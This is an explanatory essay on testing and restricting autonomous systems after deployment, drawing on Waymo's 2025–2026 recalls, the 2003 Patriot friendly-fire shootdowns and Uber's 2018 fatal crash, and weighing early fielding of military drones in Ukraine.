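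### The evidence for a wider envelope

The army first needs to test the repaired truck at dusk. The old version failed in 6% of its dusk runs. If the repair did nothing, the truck would still have a 29% chance of completing 20 dusk runs without a failure, so 20 clean runs are weak evidence that the repair worked. For 50 runs, that chance is below 5%. The army would still need about 300 clean runs to show that the failure rate at dusk is below 1%, the standard it applied to daylight.

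The new software also needs regression tests in daylight. Repeating 300 real runs after every update would be too slow if the software changes every month. Testers can instead replay recorded drives through the new version, look for differences from the old version's behavior, and try those situations with the real truck. The recordings cover only situations that somebody thought to keep, and each test has to check the right behavior. For example, a test that ends when the truck stops for a pedestrian won't show whether it drives off again too soon.

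Service under a restriction adds less evidence for lifting it than it seems to. If the original truck makes another 10,000 daylight trips without a failure, the upper limit on its daylight failure rate falls to about 0.03%, but the evidence about dusk is still six failures in 100 runs. Pooling all the results would give six failures in 10,400 runs, or 0.06%, and make the truck look ready for dusk when it wasn't.

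Restricted service still helps find faults that have little to do with light, such as worn brakes or a weak radio. The army could also have soldiers drive the truck at dusk while the software runs without controlling it, and record what the software would have done. This is a safe way to find pedestrians the software misses, but a poor test of steering, because the software's commands don't affect what the truck does next.

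The army can then relax the restriction in steps, for instance by allowing dusk driving at low speed with a supervisor. It should decide beforehand what would make it restore the old limit. A growth curve can help it choose when to try, but can't replace test runs at dusk. Similarly, when the UN raised the speed cap in Regulation 157, each car manufacturer still had to show that its own car could handle the higher speed.

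### Changes that trigger a new review

The Department of Defense directive requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved.

After a weapon's first operational tests, testers must check that any further change, however small, hasn't weakened critical safety features. They also look for new *operating states*. For the imaginary loitering munition, these might include searching, following a target, diving and breaking off. DOT&E can require separate tests of each new or revised state. If an update changes which states can follow each other, the whole weapon may need another operational test. For example, an update that let the munition return to searching after breaking off would add no new state, but the munition could then attack after its operator thought the mission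 was over.

An enemy can also make old tests obsolete without anyone changing the weapon. The rule on new senior reviews applies to modified weapons, so an unmodified drone that meets a new kind of jammer doesn't automatically need a new review. Instead, the directive relies on the armed service that owns the drone to monitor for such changes and arrange more tests.

Civil rules on software updates vary. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, requires carmakers to check whether each update affects anything covered by the car's type approval, and to get the approval authority's agreement before releasing one that does. American federal rules let a company update its cars without prior approval, although it must file a recall if the update fixes a safety defect. In California, a company has to apply before it extends its operational design domain, but a software change can alter how a car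 drives without extending that domain.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose the truck's failure rate starts at 1%, and each update raises it by a tenth. After ten updates the rate is 2.6%. Testers who compared each version only with its predecessor would probably miss the increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first step, from 1% to 1.1%, they would need about 160,000 runs of each version.

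The total change across several updates is much easier to detect than the change from each one, so testers should regularly compare the newest version with the one the authority originally approved. The directive's wording supports this, because it refers to substantial differences from the approved weapon. But it doesn't require a full retest after a set number of updates. Unless someone tracks the total change, ten minor changes may never trigger the review that one large change would.

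Small differences between places can add up in the same way. Each new city may be much like the last, but the tenth may have weather or roads that the first did not.

### How Waymo widened its service

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Waymo's 2021 California permit allowed its cars to drive in rain and light fog. The company started carrying the public on freeways in November 2025, after almost two years of driverless freeway trips with employees. Its expansion process includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

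By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 cities. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in only five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Adding cities and road types separately is sensible, because a car that handles one city's streets may not be ready for its freeways. Even so, Waymo issued three recalls between December 2025 and July 2026 for faults that its testing had missed or underrated.

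### Stopped school buses

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 caused the first of these faults by changing how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

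Ordinary test driving would probably not have revealed this fault. Waymo knew of 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so they received about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A test drive of 100,000 miles would have had about an 8% chance of including such a violation. A regression test with a stopped school bus would have been much cheaper and more likely to find the fault, provided it ran until the bus left.

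Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case of a car illegally passing a school bus on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the repaired software reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Meanwhile, the Austin school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo refused the district's request because it considered its software fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A temporary limit would have been better, since Waymo would have lost only a few hours of service on school days and enforcing the limit would have required only a clock.

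The fix didn't end the violations. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA counted happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix may still have made violations rarer. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, so most incidents could fall in the longer period afterwards even if the rate had dropped sharply. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), but a violation leads to a citation only if someone reports it and the police act.

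At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant mistakenly answered "No", and the car drove past. This comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus. A test of the driving software alone could not have caught the assistant's mistake, so regression tests need to include remote staff whenever the car can act on their answers.

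### Flooded roads

Waymo started service in a 60-square-mile area of San Antonio in February 2026. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and slowed down but kept going, and the flood washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

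Waymo tightened its operating limits the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when flooding was likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It also paused all service in San Antonio, Traffic Technology Today reports. The recall covered software going back to March 2022, so the weakness was probably years old, and allowing the cars to drive in rain had not established that they could handle flooded roads.

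Waymo imposed the restriction quickly, but it still had no final repair when it filed the recall in May. Seven months after the San Antonio flood, it was still taking its cars off the road in the worst storms. On 18 November it suspended its Bay Area service during heavy rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes how one of its cars had stopped in front of water spouting from manholes in San Francisco and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Stopping was safer than driving into the water, but it made a traffic jam worse. Waymo then agreed to pause its San Francisco service again from 23 November, before the next storm arrived, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026).

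### Freeway roadworks

Waymo twice lifted its own limit on freeway driving in 2026, and both times more cars later entered roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives most of the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six cases, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks. |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. |
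| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. |
| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving again. |
| 16 June | It began installing software that recognised roadworks better and slowed the car near them. |
| 25 June | It began returning to freeways. |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a construction closure on US 101. |
| 11 November | California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. |

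The first repair seems to have been too narrow. It covered closures, particularly planned ones, but in May the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Before lifting the April limit, Waymo needed to test many ways of entering roadworks, including through gaps between cones.

The June repair dealt with those causes more directly, but Waymo returned to freeways only nine days after it began installing the software. It could have learned little from customer trips in that time. Suppose a fleet has one bad night a month on average. Even if a repair does nothing, the fleet has a 37% chance of getting through the next month without a bad night, and a 5% chance of getting through the next three. A company that doesn't want to wait that long has to rely on tests with staged roadworks, and Waymo hasn't shown publicly how thorough its tests were.

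The DMV's ban followed the closure of 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026) and the separate incident with police cars. Paoletto reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" despite Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. The ban covers Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026), so the company can't collect new driverless evidence on the state's freeways.

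The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Two repairs didn't hold, so the DMV would be justified in asking for more than another update. It could require Waymo's cars to pass tests on roadworks layouts the company hasn't seen, then drive on freeways with safety drivers before driving there without them.

### Testing after acceptance

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends monitoring, regular tests and red-team attacks after a system is fielded, and calls this *post-acceptance testing*. It presents this as a change from separate developmental and operational tests to evaluation throughout a system's life.

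For the supply truck, the army could log every hard stop, test a few trucks each month on a closed road at dusk, and have a red team move traffic cones. The dusk tests could help justify lifting the daylight limit, while the logs and the red team might show that a new limit is needed. All three could also improve the drivers' training. The guidebook warns that such testing may disrupt normal operations and creates data that the army has to keep secure.

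Finding a fault early helps only if somebody acts on it. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first school-bus case 44 days before any car received the repair, and the company's cars kept driving near schools throughout. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo restricted its cars within a day. The guidebook advises teams to set acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment. An army that did so could impose a limit as soon as a truck went outside its range, without waiting for engineers to find the cause.

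### Systems that keep learning

Retesting is hardest for a system that keeps learning in service, because its behaviour can change without an update. A truck that adjusts itself to dry roads all summer may handle rain worse in the autumn. In extreme cases, which machine-learning researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*, a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. If 500 trucks each learn separately, the army soon has 500 different versions, and testing each one with 300 runs would take 150,000 runs.

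The guidebook recommends continuous monitoring to catch regressions and guide retraining. That may work for frequent faults but not for a rare one, because the truck's software may have changed again before anyone has enough runs to measure it. An independent monitor can enforce the truck's speed limit whatever the software has learned, but it may not detect that the software has become slightly worse at recognising pedestrians.

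The safest arrangement is to let the trucks collect data but not change their own software. Engineers can train a new version on the combined data, test it, and release it to every truck with a set of limits specific to that version. Adaptation is slower this way, so if an enemy discovers a weakness in the software, every truck will remain vulnerable until the next version has passed its tests.

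## What happens when findings are ignored or fielding comes first?

Tests protect people only if someone acts on the results. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Earlier tests and exercises had revealed faults that contributed to the deaths. In 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber trained its staff to expect people to do this but had not designed its software to anticipate it. Both organisations relied on people to make up for a weakness in the machine without making sure those people could do so.

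### How Patriot came to fire automatically

Patriot fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, took part in early studies which suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its rules handled ambiguous situations badly. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that units should not use the mode.

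In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to manage each step of an engagement. Despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the system. It then cut training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the misuse of automation in air defence. After the 2003 deaths, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

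### The faults that tests had already found

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests showed Patriot's software could misclassify the objects its radar was tracking. Engineers didn't fully correct the problem in later versions, and the Army didn't cover it in crews' training. The Army assumed that operators would catch the mistakes, but no test had checked whether they could.

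Training exercises had also exposed problems with *identification friend or foe* (IFF), in which a battery sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft automatically answers it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the Pentagon independent advice, found that the encrypted version performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. The board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that the problem had never received enough support for a robust fix.

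Even a rare error was dangerous in Iraq because so many friendly aircraft were flying. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and about 60 Patriot units were watching. If each unit had observed each flight once, that would make about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three errors. To demonstrate a rate that low, testers would have needed about three million error-free observations, according to the formula used for the truck's clean runs. The Army therefore needed limits that would keep a mistaken classification from leading to a launch.

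### Two shootdowns and a limit that failed

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributing causes:

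- The classification rules were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's descent matched them.
- The aircraft's IFF wasn't answering, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
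- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.
- Crews had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The British inquiry calls the battery "autonomous" because its crew was largely cut off from headquarters, but the machine did not act alone. The inquiry says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says it had less than 10 seconds. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The American investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The rules had therefore allowed the shot, and disciplining the crew would not have prevented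 another.

Two days later, a Patriot system wrongly tracked a US fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board says the battery had been mistaken for an enemy missile site.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders required batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was meant to give people a second look. In early April, electromagnetic interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US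 Navy F/A-18, and the missile destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

Military investigators concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew they had hit an F/A-18, because they were shooting at a false track.

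The new limit failed because the officer thought of the "ready" order as a preparation, but in automatic mode it also removed the last barrier to a launch. The two shootdowns were less than two weeks apart, which left little time to test the procedure, but even a short drill in automatic mode could have revealed the problem.

The Air Force then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its controllers specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive before controllers can give that approval, so the restriction effectively ended Patriot's role in the war. By then the system had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. If Iraq had kept firing, a restriction this broad could have led to more deaths than it prevented.

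### What changed after the shootdowns

The Defense Science Board recommended fixing IFF, giving returning aircraft safe corridors, sharing more radar information between systems, and giving operators more control over major actions. The RAF's commander called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Army added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question Patriot's classifications.

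New software was meant to correct the faults, but friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" when it was tested, according to Hawley. The request to release the software mostly ignored the crews' difficulties. Ten years later, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

More operator control is only a partial answer. Hawley argues that people are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. An automated system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. But a large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that checks every shot. A better design would let commanders allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles while requiring approval for anything that could be an aircraft. That alone would not have saved the F/A-18, because the false track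 looked like a ballistic missile. The crews would also have needed a reliable way to check that the missile was real.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

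| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | The software changed the label to an unknown object and predicted that it would stay still. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switched between vehicle and unknown object several times. |
| 2.6 | The software changed the label to bicycle. |
| 1.5 | It changed the label back to unknown object and planned to steer around it. |
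| 1.2 | It changed the label to bicycle again, recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay. |
| 0.2 | The delay ended. The software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer away. |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier movements. It had to track someone continuously as a pedestrian before it could predict that they would cross outside a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

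Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just reduce the impact. If the car had braked at the software's maximum of 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39. This estimate ignores the time brakes take to build up force.

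The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no way to set which system's commands the brakes should follow if they conflicted. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so these results may be optimistic. But a British research centre tested the same model with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

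### An operator who wasn't watching

With the Volvo's automatic braking off, the operator was the main safeguard. According to records, her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

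Uber had made this kind of failure more likely. About five months earlier, it had cut the staff in each car from two to one, after a new tablet simplified the second person's job of recording events. Supervisors could watch videos of the operators but rarely did. Even so, in less than a year they had identified 18 operators who broke the phone rule. Uber's test group had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB notes that people get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer.

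The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

Uber's limits on the tests covered speed, road type and weather, but none dealt with the software's trouble with people on foot. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and lowered its top speed from 45 mph to 25, which cuts the braking distance by about 70%. It put two people in each car again, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It also removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's movement history when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original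 moment of impact.

### What the two cases share

The Patriot crews and the Uber operator both had to watch a machine that was usually right and overrule it within seconds when it was wrong. Both organisations had already weakened this safeguard, the Army by reducing training and experience and Uber by removing the second person, without showing that what remained was enough.

The Patriot crews did what the Army had trained them to do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the "ready" order, but Hawley considered a reprimand unwarranted. Uber's operator, by contrast, broke a clear rule, although the company had good evidence that some operators would break it.

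Uber also had much less to lose by being cautious than a Patriot crew does. A crew that holds its fire may let through a missile that kills dozens of people, while Uber could have tested at 25 mph from the start and lost only time and data.

### The case for fielding early

In Ukraine, holding back a useful weapon can lead to deaths. Ukrainian units send drone makers videos and complaints from the front, and the makers can change a radio, camera or software and send back a new version within weeks. When jamming made radio-controlled drones unreliable, both armies began using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The Brave1 trials and the online drone market build on this cycle of feedback and revision.

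The cycle has to be fast because the enemy adapts. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later the figure was 6%, because Russia had adapted its jamming. Excalibur isn't autonomous, but a drone's navigation can become obsolete just as quickly. The results of a six-month test of the shell's accuracy against the original jamming would have been out of date before the test ended.

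Autonomy has helped most at the end of a drone's flight. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target and locks the drone onto it. Software then steers the last stretch, where jamming or low altitude often breaks the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of attacks that hit from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Her estimate did not come from a controlled trial, and the real gain may be smaller. But even if the hit rate rose only from 15% to 45%, a unit that launches 1,000 drones a month would gain 300 hits in that time, and a six-month delay would mean 1,800 fewer hits.

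Drawing on interviews with members of Ukraine's armed forces and others, Steckler (2026) found in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that drone autonomy is improving but "still requires significant pilot involvement". A person usually chooses the target and decides to attack. This makes early use safer, because if the guidance fails after a pilot has picked out a tank in an open field, the drone will probably just miss.

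Steckler also warns that a country that waits for a major war to field autonomous drones may be too late. Using them well requires new training, tactics and supply chains, which an army can't create quickly, even with plenty of money. Fielding some drones in peacetime would let it start learning before lives depend on the result.

### The case against

Combat produces poor records. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, sees 30 hits and 20 misses, and loses contact with the other 50. The hit rate among the drones it can account for is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Nobody knows whether jamming, enemy fire or a software fault caused the lost contact, so engineers may spend weeks fixing the wrong problem.

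Poor testing can also slow adoption. Steckler argues that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers and also discourage people from using AI systems, because how widely people use these systems will depend on trust. A soldier who has seen one drone turn back towards its own trench may refuse to launch the next. But users can also trust a system too much, as the Patriot crews did. Good tests help because users can learn from them when a machine is likely to fail.

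Emergency shortcuts tend to become permanent. The Army included Patriot's automatic mode for unusual situations, used it in one war, and then came to rely on it. According to Hawley, people involved in Patriot's development often dismissed crew problems found in tests as training issues to fix later, and most were never addressed. The Pentagon's urgent-need waiver carries a similar risk, especially now that DOT&E has fewer people to follow up on weapons that reach troops early.

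Ukraine accepts many of these risks because it is fighting an invasion. A country at peace has more time to test and less reason to expose its soldiers to unproven machines, though it should use that time to prepare for an enemy that adapts as quickly as Russia has.

### Testing faster without testing less

Some testing is slow because of how the Pentagon organises it, so it could be faster without giving up evidence. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends placing operators with developers early on, when mistakes are cheapest to correct. A Patriot crew working with the designers might have discovered in an afternoon what the "ready" order would do in automatic mode. The report also recommends requiring companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new safety concerns, so that testers don't discover "hidden AI" late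 in the process.

CNAS wants the Pentagon to provide common, validated simulation tools and models of enemy threats, which would save programmes a lot of duplicated work. But a mistake in a shared model, such as jamming that is too weak, would make every drone tested against it look more capable than it is.

CNAS also proposes adapting test-safety rules to uncrewed machines, since a crash usually endangers fewer people when nobody is on board. Testers could then try risky manoeuvres sooner on an empty range. They would need to keep stricter rules when people are nearby, as they were when a Navy drone boat capsized a crewed support boat.

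The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) proposes replacing testing built around purchasing decisions with continuous development and testing, along with continuous assessment of what enemies can do. The board notes that people learn a lot about a system after formal testing ends, and it wants to close the gap between operational testing and training. If units recorded their exercises properly, a week of training against a new jammer could also serve as a test.

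Continuous testing would suit drones whose opponents change tactics every month, but it would not by itself have prevented the Patriot deaths, because exercises had already revealed the IFF fault and nobody had fixed it. Continuous testing also needs a rule about what happens after a test finds a fault. For example, each serious finding could be assigned to a named official and given a deadline. After the deadline, a restriction would apply automatically until engineers had fixed the fault and tested the repair.

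Steckler argues for modernising testing and oversight instead of eliminating them, by investing in red teams and test sites, setting clear minimum requirements, and rewarding people who report problems candidly. Steckler also wants the Pentagon to accept more operational risk and abandon failures quickly. These aims are compatible if the minimum requirements cover the most dangerous failures. The requirements should stop an army from giving soldiers a drone that sometimes attacks them, but still let it learn from one that often misses its target.

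### Whom a failure would hurt

Whether it is reasonable to test a system while it is in use depends mainly on who it would hurt if it failed. The table gives a rough guide.

| System and setting | Who is most at risk | How much testing in use is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap drone attacking a target chosen by its pilot, with no civilians nearby | Soldiers who were counting on the strike | A lot, once tests show that it is safe to launch |
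| A supply truck on a route used only by soldiers | Soldiers near the truck | Some, at low speed and with a reliable way to stop it |
| A self-driving car on public roads | People who never agreed to take part | Only in small steps, with proven supervision and independent emergency braking |
| An air-defence system in automatic mode under busy airspace | Friendly aircrews and airline passengers | Very little until crews have shown that they can stop a mistaken launch |
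| A munition that chooses its own targets near civilians | Civilians | None until tests elsewhere show that it can tell them from its targets |

The same machine can belong in different rows depending on where it is used. A drone that steers itself towards a tank may be ready for use in an empty field, but in a town the same guidance could lock onto a bus. Soldiers have limited choice about taking part, so their commanders still owe them basic tests and an honest account of the known faults.

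Testing in use works best for failures that are frequent, visible and minor. A unit will soon notice that a drone's battery dies in the cold, but it may use an air-defence system for years before a friendly aircraft matches the wrong classification rule. Similarly, Cruise's taxis drove millions of miles before one dragged a pedestrian. Staged tests have to come first for failures like these.

Urgency can strengthen the case for fielding a weapon before testing is complete, because withholding it may also kill people. An interceptor still in testing is easier to justify over a city under nightly missile attack than over a quiet border. Even then, commanders can keep friendly aircraft out of its firing area until tests show that it can reliably distinguish them from missiles.
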